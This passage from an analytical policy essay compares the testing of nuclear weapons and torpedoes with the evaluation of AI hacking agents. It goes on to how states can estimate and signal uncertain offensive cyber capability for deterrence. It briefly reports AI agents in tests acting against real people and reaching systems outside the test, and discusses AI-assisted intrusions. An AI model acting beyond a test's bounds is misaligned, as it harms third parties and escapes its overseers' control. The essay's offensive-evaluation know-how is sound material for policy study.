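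Overestimates are more common in these cases, probably because a weapon has to work at every stage and any untested stage may fail. Bravo was underestimated because its designers had missed a source of energy, an error that a state looking only for defects would not have found.

Leaders rarely heard about the doubt in time. Submariners' complaints had to get past a Bureau that could point to favourable statistics. Nobody could warn the president about the W47's safety device until the laboratory had found the corrosion. Schlesinger is the exception, though he could report only that a test was missing, not that he knew of a flaw. In Iraq, it was the leader who knew and his generals who did not.

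The defects do not appear to have weakened deterrence while they stayed secret. The W47's duds could have reduced Moscow's fear of Polaris only if Moscow had learned about them, and there is no public evidence that it did. Iraq may even have deterred its neighbours with weapons it did not have. The states suffered when they had to use the weapon, as with the Mark 14, or when a rival acted on the same false belief, as the United States did in Iraq.

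### What carries over to AI

The clearest difference between these weapons and AI agents is the cost of testing. Miller and colleagues wrote that a warhead in the stockpile usually had fewer than ten nuclear tests during its development and later life. A state could run an AI agent hundreds of times on a simulated network for about $50,000 and record every command. A submarine captain often couldn't tell whether his torpedo had exploded too early, but an agency that reads its records carefully should find a fault like the jammed firing pin within days.

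But running many tests mostly reduces scatter, and the missile engineers' harder problem was bias. However often an agent attacks a range, the results will be misleading if the target's network differs from the range in a way that matters. The agency can reduce this error by studying the target and copying more of it, as the makers of the Stuxnet sabotage software did when they practised on replica equipment, but it cannot be sure it has copied the right things.

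The torpedo recorder is a warning about how to build those tests. An agency might use one copy of an AI model as the attacker, a second as the defender and a third to judge whether the attack left traces. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of trace, all three copies will overlook it, and the attacker will get an excellent score for stealth despite leaving traces. The agency could reduce this risk by using a different model as the defender or, better, experienced human defenders.

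One fault can hide another in AI agents too. Claude Mythos Preview failed at an early stage of the Cooling Tower range, so the test did not show how skilled it was with industrial machinery. Testers can avoid this problem by starting some runs at later stages. The Navy could have done the equivalent before the war by firing at a steel plate.

Other lessons from physical weapons transfer less well to AI agents. After the Navy had repaired the Mark 14 torpedo, it used the weapon for decades. But the owner of a target network can patch a flaw or hire new security staff at any time, so a test result from March may be wrong in June even though the agent has not changed, and the agency may not notice.

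A warhead's yield also has a physical limit, which has no equivalent for an AI agent. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium releases about 17 kilotons, the most any design can get from its fission. Bravo's designers were wrong about which material counted as fuel, but after correcting that mistake they could calculate a maximum yield. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the most a model could do to a computer network.

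An AI agent also differs from a warhead in that its results depend on how much effort its operators put in. So a state may overestimate what its agent would do against a defended target while underestimating what the model could do with more work. AISI was surprised by the Zero Energy result because it had underestimated what the model could do, much as Bravo's designers had underestimated the bomb's yield.

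Finally, having many weapons protects against individual failures, but not against a fault they all share. Polaris could tolerate a high failure rate because each submarine carried 16 missiles. But seven American warhead designs turned out to have the same unexpected problem with radioactive ageing. A state that runs all its cyber operations on one AI model has a similar weakness. A rival that learns to recognise how that model works may detect the state's agents in many networks at once.

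## How can a state estimate a capability it cannot fully test?

The United States carried out its last underground nuclear test in September 1992, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019). Since then it has had to judge its warheads without exploding any, and has developed a formal method for doing so. AI agents are far easier to test than warheads, but no agency can try every target or every kind of elicitation, so agencies also have to estimate capabilities they have not observed.

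### Nuclear weapons without nuclear explosions

Scientists at three national laboratories still have plenty of evidence about the warheads: records of old tests, computer simulations, inspections of sample warheads and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Every year the laboratories' directors write to the energy secretary to say whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing. In 2001 the laboratories began to organise this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). GAO reported that by 2006 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, had endorsed QMU as its principal method.

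A warhead works only if every step in a series succeeds. For each critical step, the scientists estimate the margin, M, by which the expected performance exceeds the point of failure. They also estimate the uncertainty, U, which is how far off those two figures could be. If M/U is above 1, the step should work even if both figures are wrong in the worst direction.

The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gave a simple example in an evaluation of QMU that Congress had requested and that came out in 2009. Suppose a detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. Then

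M = 150 − 100 = 50 volts

U = 10 + 5 = 15 volts

M/U = 50 ÷ 15 = 3.3

In the worst case, the system supplies 140 volts to a detonator that needs 105, which is still enough. If ageing reduced the supply to 110 volts, M/U would fall to 0.67. In the worst case, the detonator would then receive 100 volts when it needs 105, and the warhead might fail.

A ratio just above 1 is not very reassuring, partly because the laboratories had not agreed on what U meant. Some figures might represent one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, and others two. Suppose M/U is exactly 1 in the detonator example, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The chance of failure is about 9% if U means one standard deviation, but 0.4% if it means two.

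The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the main chapter of the evaluation, called QMU a "sound and valuable framework" but raised several concerns. The laboratories' list of critical steps was incomplete. Their simulations left out some physics and used four adjustable settings in place of processes that scientists did not fully understand. Nobody had a reliable way to tell how accurate a simulation would be for a design unlike those already tested. The method therefore depended heavily on the judgement of experienced designers. The National Academies thought the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if it was "close" enough to tested designs, but told them to look for ways to measure closeness.

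The incomplete list is the most worrying of these problems. A QMU analysis would have missed the W47's faulty safety device unless someone had already thought of corrosion.

A state may prefer estimates even when it could run a test. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions (Lewis and Stein 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Experts expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same, which would help them catch up on nuclear knowledge (Losey 2025, *Experts*). In September 2026 NNSA ran an experiment in Nevada that used only chemical explosives (NNSA 2026).

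### Margins for an AI agent

An agency could calculate similar margins for an AI agent. In an invented example, the agent needs 10 minutes, give or take 2, to move on from the first machine it breaks into, and the target's security staff need 30 minutes, give or take 8, to cut that machine off. The margin is 20 minutes and the uncertainty 10, so M/U is 2. Then the target's owner installs an AI system that cuts machines off in 12 minutes, give or take 3. The margin drops to 2 minutes, the uncertainty to 5, and M/U to 0.4, so the agent will now often be caught even though it is as capable as before.

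A foreign government can change its own network's defences at any time, probably without the agency noticing, but it has no control over the voltage an American detonator needs.

The steps of an attack are also hard to list in advance. The steps in a warhead's detonation follow a known order, but an agent may skip a step or find another route. On the Zero Energy range, the Astra models found attack paths that AISI had not deliberately put there. An analyst who had listed the likely routes and found a poor margin on each would have underestimated the models.

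Finally, warhead designers have a physical theory, however incomplete, that lets them calculate what changing a part will do. No comparable theory exists for language models, so an agency can only learn how a new tool or a larger budget will affect its agent by trying it.

So a state can't use QMU to find the limits of its AI, but parts of the method are still useful. The National Academies thought M/U was most effective for tracking changes over time, for example to decide when to replace an ageing gas bottle in a warhead. An agency could likewise measure every month how fast its AI agent moves and how fast defenders respond in exercises, to see whether the margin is shrinking.

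The evaluation also distinguished two situations that officials could easily describe in the same words. In one, 90% of a type of warhead will work, so using two raises the chance of at least one success to 99%. In the other, scientists are 90% sure that every warhead will work and think there is a 10% chance that none will, so a second warhead adds nothing. An agency that gives its AI agent "a 90% chance" against a network should say which it means, because trying again helps if the agent fails at random but won't help much if the doubt is whether it can beat the network's defences at all.

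### Raising the budget until the score levels off

The most direct way to look for the limit of a model's ability is to keep increasing its token budget until it stops improving. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. A failure at that budget would be much better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a failure at a smaller one.

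Telling whether a curve is flat takes many runs. For their hacking tasks, McFadyen and colleagues used a threshold for flatness equivalent to a rise of about 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of the budget. They made five attempts at each task, or 355 per model, so one success in the second half of the budget would have left the curve flat, while two would have made it count as rising. Luck could therefore easily decide a close case.

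A curve can also flatten for reasons that have little to do with the model's limits, such as a cap on the number of turns. On The Last Ones, two of five models levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have levelled off because it lacked the ability to go further, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, reported no plateau in the seven models it compared.

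If an agent's score keeps rising with spending, there is no plateau to report. In a July 2026 note on ways to measure agents, METR suggested reporting how much each increase in spending improves the score. An official could then decide whether, say, five more points might be worth paying for another doubling. METR also warned that an agent may choose a different strategy if it knows it has a large budget, so stopping a long run early may give a different result from telling the agent at the start that it has little time.

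### Forecasting long runs from short ones

Hundreds of long runs can be slow and expensive, so AISI is developing ways to forecast results at large budgets from results at smaller ones, though it still lists this as an open question.

The most useful pattern so far is AISI's finding that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises with the time the task takes a human, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. If an agent needs 5 million tokens for a one-hour task, it would need between about 66 million and 200 million for a 40-hour one. A failure after 50 million tokens would then be weak evidence that the agent can't do the longer task. The relationship is loose, and a typical run may need more tokens, since AISI used only the successful runs that used the fewest tokens.

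This can show that a test was too short, but it can't predict the result of a longer one. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a study outside security, asked agents to write practice tasks for other AI models. When Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its score nearly tripled, from 0.184 to 0.541, and it improved most on the group of tasks where it had done worst. With more time, it could try its drafts on the model it was writing for and adjust their difficulty. Hacking may work the same way, because an agent on a small budget may have time to explore a network but not to build an exploit, see it fail and fix it.

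Even the cost of a run is hard to forecast. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tried to predict how much agents would spend on coding tasks left out of its calculations. Without a trial run on the new task, the correlation between predicted and actual cost was only 0.08, where 1 would be perfect. A state can make trial runs on a copy of a foreign network, but a trial on the real one may reveal the operation.

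Officials can also forecast the next model's ability from the trend in earlier ones. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a largely correct forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software benchmark would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in about a year. AISI's forecasts for hacking were less accurate. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of how long the length of tasks AI can complete takes to double from eight months to 4.7. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the new trend by a wide margin. The comparison is a little unfair, because a benchmark score can't go above 100% while task length has no maximum, but a state asking what its AI will be able to do next year has to make the harder kind of forecast.

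### Competing teams and further training

An agency that relies on one test team will find it hard to know how much that team has missed. It could have two teams work separately, then apply a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose both teams get the same model and the same 50 hacking tasks. The first team gets the model to solve 12 tasks and the second gets it to solve 10, including 6 of the first team's 12. The second team found half of the first team's tasks, so its 10 are probably about half of everything the model could solve, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so they probably missed about four.

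This estimate is too low if the teams think alike, because they will find and miss the same capabilities. At least one team should therefore come from outside the agency, ideally from the company that made the model. The method also leaves out any capability that requires a technique neither team has, so it is better for checking how thorough the teams were than for setting an upper limit on what the model can do.

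A team can improve a lot in a short time. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI-run attack tests, so he had a reason to make this sound impressive. He also said that current tests measured only the "most bare bones fundamentals". If he is right, competing teams will soon all score close to 100% on the public benchmarks an agency uses. Classified benchmarks may stay useful longer, if only because developers can't train on them.

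Fine-tuning is useful when a state has the model's weights. Safety researchers who train a model on a task often can't tell whether they have revealed a hidden skill or taught a new one. That distinction doesn't matter to a state that wants to know what it could do with the model, since it can use either kind of skill. The state should train the model on some simulated networks and test it on others, because otherwise a high score may only show that the model has memorised the answers. If the score keeps rising as the model trains on more networks, the state has not yet found the limit of what the model can do. Even a score that stops rising shows only the limit of that kind of training, so the disappointing results with gpt-oss may be a poor guide to what a stronger model trained on secret data could do.

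### Defended ranges and repeated tests

An agency can find out how much defenders matter by testing the same agent on a range with nobody watching and then against the best defenders it can find. Most real targets will fall between the two. If the agent succeeds about as often in both cases, the agency has much less reason to worry about how alert the target's staff are. If the success rate drops from 90% to 10%, the agency needs better intelligence about those staff more than it needs a better model.

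More realistic tests can be dangerous. After a few agents used their internet access to act against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only around the end of September. A similar pause could leave a state without new results for weeks, possibly just when a new model arrives.

Estimates go out of date quickly. CSIS recommends that agencies repeat their evaluations regularly, and again after any material change in a model's performance. For offensive operations, a change in the target's defences should also be a reason to test again.

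Repeated tests need not cost much. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a free tool that ends testing once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, though a tester who had planned fewer runs would save less. The tool flags the need for more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single success may then be the most important result. For example, an agent that gets into one network in 200 is nearly useless against a particular ministry, but if a state used it on 1,000 similar networks and the attempts were independent, the agent would almost certainly get into at least one.

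### A report for the minister

Suppose an agency has copied a foreign ministry's network as well as it can and put human defenders on it. Its operators and agent take control of the copy in 14 of 40 runs. A second team spends three months improving the agent, with further training and a larger token budget, and succeeds in 12 of 20. The agency thinks there is a 70% chance that the copy is accurate enough for these results to apply to the real network, and assumes that the agent would fail there if it isn't. A useful report based on these invented figures might read as follows.

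| Part of the report | What it tells the minister |
|---|---|
| Floor | On our copy of the network, the current agent succeeds at least one time in five. We can't promise any success on the real one. |
| Central estimate | One attempt on the real network has about a 25% chance of success. |
| Plausible ceiling | If our copy is accurate, the improved agent might succeed up to 80% of the time. More work could raise this further. |
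| Expiry date | 1 March 2027, or the day we change the agent or learn that the ministry has changed its defences. |

The floor comes from the first team's 14 successes, which fit a true rate between about 21% and 52%. The central estimate is the measured 35% multiplied by the 70% chance that the copy is accurate. The ceiling is about 81%, the top of the 36% to 81% range that fits the second team's result. The agency should say that the ceiling is a judgement about what is plausible, especially if the score was still rising when the tokens ran out.

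The minister should also hear what a second or third attempt would achieve. If the copy is accurate and a failed attempt doesn't alert the defenders, three attempts with the current agent raise the overall chance to about 51%. More attempts can't raise it above 70%, because the agency may have copied the network wrongly. Better intelligence about the target might therefore help more than another month of work on the agent.

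CSIS proposes that evaluators state what outcome they tested, who was using the model and what human help was still necessary. Here, that might mean telling the minister that the operators started with a stolen password. Without that detail, the minister could easily think the agent can break in from outside by itself.

Percentages close to 100 can also mislead. METR suggests counting the "nines" in a success rate, so that 90% is one nine and 99% is two, which makes small differences near the top easier to see. If an agent has to pass through 20 machines unnoticed, a 95% chance on each gives it a 36% chance of getting through them all, and a 99% chance on each gives it an 82% chance. A minister who reads only that stealth has improved by four points will miss that the chance of getting through unnoticed has more than doubled.

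The ceiling is the hardest part of the report for a minister to check. One way to check it is to make the agency write down its ceiling before every new test and count how often the result exceeds it. AISI's expectation that Zero Energy would hold for much longer would have counted as a miss. If the agency says only one result in ten should exceed its ceilings, but four of the last ten did, the minister should assume the next ceiling is also too low.

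## Can a state deter with a capability it is not sure it has?

A state may be able to deter a foreign government by threatening to break into its foreign ministry's network, even if the state puts its AI agent's chance of success at only 25%. Only the state's own minister and a few officials have seen that estimate. If the foreign government thinks the agent would probably succeed, the threat may work without the agent being tested.

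### Two beliefs

Deterrence by punishment works through what the target believes. Suppose a government is considering a cyberattack on its neighbour's ports. The attack would be worth 3 to it, in some common unit of value, and a successful reprisal would cost it 10. The neighbour's threat deters it if

chance of a reprisal × chance that the reprisal works × 10 > 3

The target makes its own estimates of the chance of a reprisal and the chance that it works. A target that is certain of a reprisal and gives it an 80% chance of working expects to lose 8, so it leaves the ports alone. The neighbour's engineers may privately put the chance of it working at 40% or 10%, but this doesn't matter if the target doesn't find out. The W47's duds could have left American deterrence intact for the same reason.

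Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, thought that American doubts about the effects of a cyberattack did not matter on their own. But a rival that notices those doubts may conclude that Washington would never use so uncertain a weapon. The rival would then no longer expect a reprisal, even if it still believed that the weapon would work.

### When a state would carry out its threat

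The state's own estimate matters once the threat has failed and it has to decide whether to act. Let *m* be the chance of success as the state sees it. Success is worth *b*, for example because it punishes the rival and discourages others. The operation costs *c* whether or not it works, mainly in access and software flaws that the state can't use again. A visible failure costs a further *f* in embarrassment and exposed methods. If doing nothing counts as zero, the state gains from acting only when *mb* − (1 − *m*)*f* − *c* is at least zero, which means

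*m* ≥ (*c* + *f*) ÷ (*b* + *f*)

With *b* = 10, *c* = 2 and *f* = 4, the threshold is 6 ÷ 14, or about 0.43. A state with *m* = 0.40 expects to lose 0.4 by acting, so it does nothing. A target that knows this can ignore the threat, even if it thinks the agent's real chance of success is 0.8. The target might well think so, because it knows how weak its own defences are.

How sure the state is about *m* does not affect this decision. Suppose one state has tested its agent hundreds of times on an accurate copy of the target and knows that it succeeds half the time. Another has done little testing and thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Both states have an average estimate of 50% and expect to gain 1 by acting. A risk-neutral state, which cares only about its average gain, should therefore carry out the threat in either case. Uncertainty about the success rate matters only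 if the state can try more than once, in which case the well-tested agent has the advantage.

So a state can make a sensible threat without resolving its doubt, provided its average estimate of the success rate is about right. That average is easy to get wrong from test results. If an agency reports that its agent succeeds "at least 20% of the time" and officials put 0.20 into the formula, they will expect to lose 3.2 and drop the threat. But if the true rate could plausibly be anything from 20% to 80%, the average might be 50%, which would make the threat worth carrying out. The average also has to account for a real target's defenders, who may lower the success rate.

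The formula leaves out the risk that a reprisal will do too much damage rather than too little, which Libicki considers a serious problem. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of failing, a 40% chance of doing the intended damage, and a 30% chance of spreading to hospitals, which would cost the state 6. The expected result is then a loss of 1. If the state could be sure the agent would not spread to hospitals, the agent's 70% chance of getting in would give an expected gain of 3.8. The damage is also hard to predict because, as Libicki points out, it depends mostly on how long the victim takes to recover, which neither side may know.

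### How private doubt reaches the target

Officials who doubt their agent will probably choose vague words, such as a promise to "consider all options". Confident governments use the same phrases, so a target can't infer much from them. It can learn more from hesitation. Libicki expected rivals to become more realistic about American restraint each time the United States passed up a chance to retaliate. When he wrote, it had never openly used a cyberattack as a reprisal. Results can also leak, as the disputed story about Mythos and the NSA's classified networks did. Doubtful officials may also make no threat at all, for fear that the target will ignore it and force them to act, so doubt can undermine deterrence even if the target never learns of it.

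Much of the evidence that Western officials are unsure what their AI can do in cyber operations is public. In the RAND report *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) told American policymakers that the precise capabilities of AI-enabled operations were unknown. A rival's planners can read this report and AISI's test results, so they can make a fair guess at how unsure those officials are.

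Publicity can also make a rival think more highly of a state's AI. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In August the consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to the US government, announced in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that a leading model could carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself.

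*UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese security executive who accused Western countries of sparing no effort to turn AI into a weapon. It also repeats a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA to help the agency use Mythos in offensive operations. If that report is right, Anthropic helped the NSA despite its quarrel with the Pentagon. The Global Times has its own reasons to portray the West as dangerous, so the article is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe.

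Still, the United States probably finds it easier to convince rivals that it could hurt them than that it would. In 2015 President Obama said of American cyber capabilities that "we're still the best at this", and few rivals would have disagreed. Yet *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that the country had no credible deterrent against Chinese hacking of its critical networks.

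### The cost of backing down

So far, doing nothing has cost nothing. But a leader who makes a public threat and then does not act may lose votes at home and the trust of allies. If backing down costs *a*, the state acts when

*m* ≥ (*c* + *f* − *a*) ÷ (*b* + *f*)

With *a* = 2, the threshold drops from 0.43 to 0.29. The state with *m* = 0.40 will now carry out its threat, because an expected loss of 0.4 is better than a certain loss of 2. A target that knows this and still gives the agent an 80% chance of success expects to lose 8, so it has good reason to hold back. The public threat is now credible, even though the state is no more confident in its agent than before.

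The drawback is that if the target goes ahead anyway, the state will launch an attack that it expects will leave it worse off. But if successful deterrence is worth 5 to the state, the threat is still worth making as long as it has more than about a 7% chance of working.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) calls this method "tying hands". According to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed it in the 1950s, when the United States was looking for ways to convince others that it would go to war for distant allies. Fearon compared it with sinking costs, which means paying in advance for something such as mobilising troops. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. Slantchev objected that military moves tie hands and sink costs at once, so mobilisation may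 be a better signal than Fearon's comparison suggests.

Tying hands is difficult with cyber threats because so much happens in secret. Voters can't punish a leader for abandoning a private threat. After a public threat, the leader can still hint that the response was secret. Libicki notes that the United States may have answered North Korea's hack of Sony or Russia's hack of the Democratic National Committee with cyber operations, but the public can't tell. For many cyber threats, *a* is therefore probably close to zero.

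### Bluffing, sometimes by accident

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, meaning they never send a costly signal and then fail to respond when a rival challenges them. Real leaders sometimes bluff, which Fearon described as a puzzle.

Doubt about one's own capability may explain some of these cases. Fearon was studying how leaders communicate their interests, which they presumably know. A state may make a sincere threat when it puts its agent's chance of success at 40%, then learn during the crisis that the target has changed its defences and the chance is now 10%. Acting would now mean an expected loss of 4.6, against 2 for backing down, so the state backs down. To everyone else this looks like a failed bluff.

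A state could also bluff deliberately. If it knows its agent has only a 10% chance of succeeding, it will not carry out the threat, and it will lose 2 if the target calls the bluff. With deterrence worth 5, the threat is still worth making if it has more than about a 29% chance of working. Bluffing is tempting with AI because the target can't count agents by satellite as it might count tanks. But if weak states bluff often, targets will learn to ignore threats even from states whose agents do work.

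### Showing what the agent can do

A state could try to convince the target with a demonstration. Libicki examined this idea for the Pentagon in a 2013 RAND report, *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*. According to a 2013 ClearanceJobs news article, *Hacking for Changing*, he thought brandishing should declare a capability, suggest that the state might use it in particular circumstances, and indicate that it would really hurt.

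Al Jundi's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a summary of the report, explains how a demonstration might work. The attacker breaks into a system and leaves a trail that the target's leaders are sure to hear about. After several such intrusions, they may conclude that the attacker can get in whenever it likes. But getting in is much easier than causing lasting disruption, which requires the attacker to know what makes the system fail and to keep its administrators from quickly repairing it. The intrusions may still frighten a target that doesn't see this difference, but a target that does may decide that it could disconnect the system in wartime or fight on without it.

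Demonstrating a cyber capability also uses up part of it. Libicki warned in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009) that using cyberattacks quickly depletes them. *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, a 2023 War on the Rocks article, lists this among sceptics' main reasons for doubting that states can coerce each other with cyber operations.

Another article in War on the Rocks suggests turning this weakness into an advantage by deliberately revealing one method. The target would learn something about what else the state might have. It would also see evidence of resolve, because the state would be giving up a method that may have been expensive to develop, a sunk cost in Fearon's sense.

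AI would probably make revealing a new flaw better evidence of a state's capability but worse evidence of its resolve. If a state's agent can find new flaws easily, the state can reveal several without losing much, and the target may reasonably conclude that there are more. But because the state gives up so little, revealing them does little to show that it would accept the risks of a reprisal.

The target should also remember that the state chose what to show. A state whose agent succeeded once in 200 attempts can show only that success.

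### Keeping the rival guessing

A state may do better by neither demonstrating nor denying its capability. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small country that may have acquired advanced weapons and a big one deciding whether to attack it. Some big powers in the model would attack in any case and others never would. The small country's weapons matter only to opportunists, who would attack an unarmed country but not an armed one.

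The opportunist attacks if inspectors reveal that the small country is unarmed, but has to guess if the country refuses inspection. Suppose the opportunist would gain 3 from an attack either way, but would also lose 10 if the country turned out to have weapons. Then any chance above 30% that the country is armed is enough to deter it. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt", a phrase they take from a history of the Iraq war, and give Israel and Saddam Hussein's Iraq as examples.

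Ambiguity has benefits for both sides in this model. The small country gets some protection without weapons, so it has less reason to buy them, and the big power may face fewer armed neighbours. But ambiguity also leads to mistakes, because an opportunist with more to gain may attack a country that has weapons and would have deterred it by revealing them.

The small country in the model knows whether it is armed. But the opportunist acts on its own estimate of the country's strength, so the same protection extends to a state that does not know how strong it is. Such a state may even find ambiguity easier to maintain. In simpler models, silence reveals that a country is weak, because a strong one would have shown its weapons. A rival can infer less from the silence of a state that may not know what its AI can do.

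The comparison is limited because the model leaves out the decision to respond. An armed country in the model always hurts its attacker, whereas a state with an AI agent has to choose to use it. Ambiguity about the agent's ability does not deter a rival that believes the state wouldn't dare use it.

Ambiguity also works best against rivals that assume the worst. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models American policy on Taiwan and finds that an ambiguous promise gives the most deterrence, because China acts as if the United States would defend the island and Taiwan acts as if it would not. Libicki, however, argues that anyone willing to provoke the United States is probably an optimist who will assume that an uncertain cyberattack won't work. Of two threats with the same average damage, the more predictable one should therefore deter him more. There is little evidence from real cyber threats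 to settle this, but Libicki's argument seems stronger for the rivals that matter most, because cautious governments are less likely to be planning an attack.

### Specific and general threats

A state can threaten a specific action, such as shutting down a particular power grid, or promise an unspecified response. The choice affects how much the state loses if it fails and how much it loses if it backs down. The table uses the same formula as before, with *b* = 10 and *c* = 2. The other figures are again invented.

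| Kind of threat | Cost of failure (*f*) | Cost of backing down (*a*) | Lowest *m* at which the state acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 4 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Public, no target named | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Public, target named | 8 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Private, with failures that stay secret | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

Naming the target makes failure more embarrassing, because everyone will see that the power stayed on. The state with *m* = 0.40 would therefore carry out a general threat but not a specific one. This result depends on the numbers chosen. If naming the grid also raised the penalty for backing down to 3, the threshold would fall to 0.39 and the state would be barely willing to act.

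A specific threat probably lowers *m* too, because the grid's owner can fix its software, hire more staff or disconnect it from the internet. Libicki cites Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke's argument that the option to disconnect limits the value of any cyber threat, though he adds that disconnecting gets more expensive every year as countries depend more on their networks.

With a general threat, the state can choose whichever network its agent handles best. If it can quietly try five networks, each with an independent 40% chance of success, it has about a 92% chance of getting into at least one. But the rival may not care much about that network, and the chances are not independent if the rival uses the same defences everywhere.

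A specific threat may also require years of preparation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, forecast that attackers might have to intrude deep into a network well before an attack to get past machine-learning defences. The target could easily mistake such an intrusion for the start of the attack. Libicki argues that a missile threatens anything in its range, but even the owner of a cyber weapon can't fully know whether it will work against a particular country until its operators have got into the networks there.

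Governments rarely say in advance how they would retaliate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, recommends that the United States say clearly which acts it won't tolerate but keep its possible responses to itself. This suits a state that is unsure of its AI, because it can make its objections clear without promising that a particular attack will work. The agenda also recommends that the government agree with AI companies on what each will do, because the companies own the most important systems. Without such an agreement, a rival that remembers how Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 in June might wonder whether the state would still have access to its best model in a crisis.

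### Leaving something to chance

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) devotes a chapter to "the threat that leaves something to chance". Leaders may be unable to convince a rival that they would deliberately start a nuclear war. But they can let a crisis continue in which war might break out through accident or panic, and the rival may give way to end that risk.

Schelling's threat depends on the chance that things turn out worse than anyone intends. An AI agent's chance of failing doesn't create that kind of threat, because it only makes the expected punishment smaller. But an agent might also do more harm than intended, since agents in the 2026 tests sometimes reached systems outside the test. Suppose a state keeps agents inside a rival's electricity network during a crisis, and there is a 10% chance that one of them causes a blackout, which would be a loss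 of 40 for the rival. The rival's expected loss is 4, which would outweigh a gain of 3 even if the state never intended to cause a blackout.

Two conditions make this kind of threat hard to use. The state making it has to accept some of the danger itself, because the rival may treat an accidental blackout as an act of war. It also has to be able to remove the risk once the rival complies, or the rival gains nothing by complying. A state that is unsure what its AI agents can do may be just as unsure that it can stop them.

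### Other ways to punish

Many writers, including Borghard and Lonergan in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), think cyber threats have little power to coerce by themselves. Libicki notes that such arguments rest largely on how hard it is to know how much damage one country can do to another. Gartzke and Lindsay, in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), see cyber operations mainly as a complement to other kinds of power. They make an exception for operations against a rival's nuclear command systems, which can undermine deterrence and make war more likely.

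Combining a cyber threat with another threat can deter a target even when it doubts the agent will work. Suppose the target expects sanctions to do it 2 units of harm and thinks the agent has a 20% chance of doing 10, which is an expected harm of 2. Neither threat alone outweighs a gain of 3 from the act the state wants to deter, but together they amount to 4. Failure by the agent also embarrasses the state less, because the public can see that it has responded with sanctions.

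Libicki warns that adding a cyber option can weaken deterrence. Suppose the target used to think there was a 20% chance of an air strike that would do 20 units of damage, an expected loss of 4. Then the state advertises its AI agent, and the target concludes that the state would use the agent instead of an air strike. If the agent has a 20% chance of doing 10 units of damage, the expected loss falls to 2, and the target goes ahead. Lindsay and Gartzke, in *Consequences of Complexity*, describe a more general version of the problem, in which each new means of harming others tends to make threats harder to interpret. Libicki advised brandishing cyberattacks only against aggression that comes through cyberspace, where the reprisal will look proportionate.

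### Does deterrence fit cyberspace at all?

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett think the United States was wrong to build its cyber strategy around deterrence. *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller 2017) summarises their case. Deterrence tries to avoid contact with an enemy, but rivals are in constant contact on the networks they share. It also requires knowing who attacked, and skilled attackers hide their identity. Fischerkeller and Harknett recommend operating continuously to gain advantages directly. A state that followed this advice would gain little from a rival overestimating its AI agent, because its advantages would depend on what the agent could actually do.

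Their argument is most convincing for everyday spying and theft, which threats of punishment have not stopped. It is weaker for an attack that blacks out a city, because the victim would try much harder to identify the culprit and could respond with more than a cyberattack.

AI may also reduce the value of cyber threats. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, April 2026) argues that AI makes attacks cheaper without making advanced ones more effective, because models are good at detection and bad at deception. Its best example is the Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about 30 organisations in 2025, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the work, and got into only a few. A reprisal usually has to hit one particular target, so a method like that would probably have failed. Maschmeyer expects states to use cyber operations less often as a result, though some might gamble everything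 on one dramatic strike.

He thought models struggled to produce original attacks, but since April the Astra models have done so on Zero Energy. His point about deception has held up better, given Irregular's nearly flat evasion scores. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* takes a position in between and expects AI to help attackers in the short term and defenders later. If so, a threat that is credible now may not be in a few years, even if the state keeps improving its agent.

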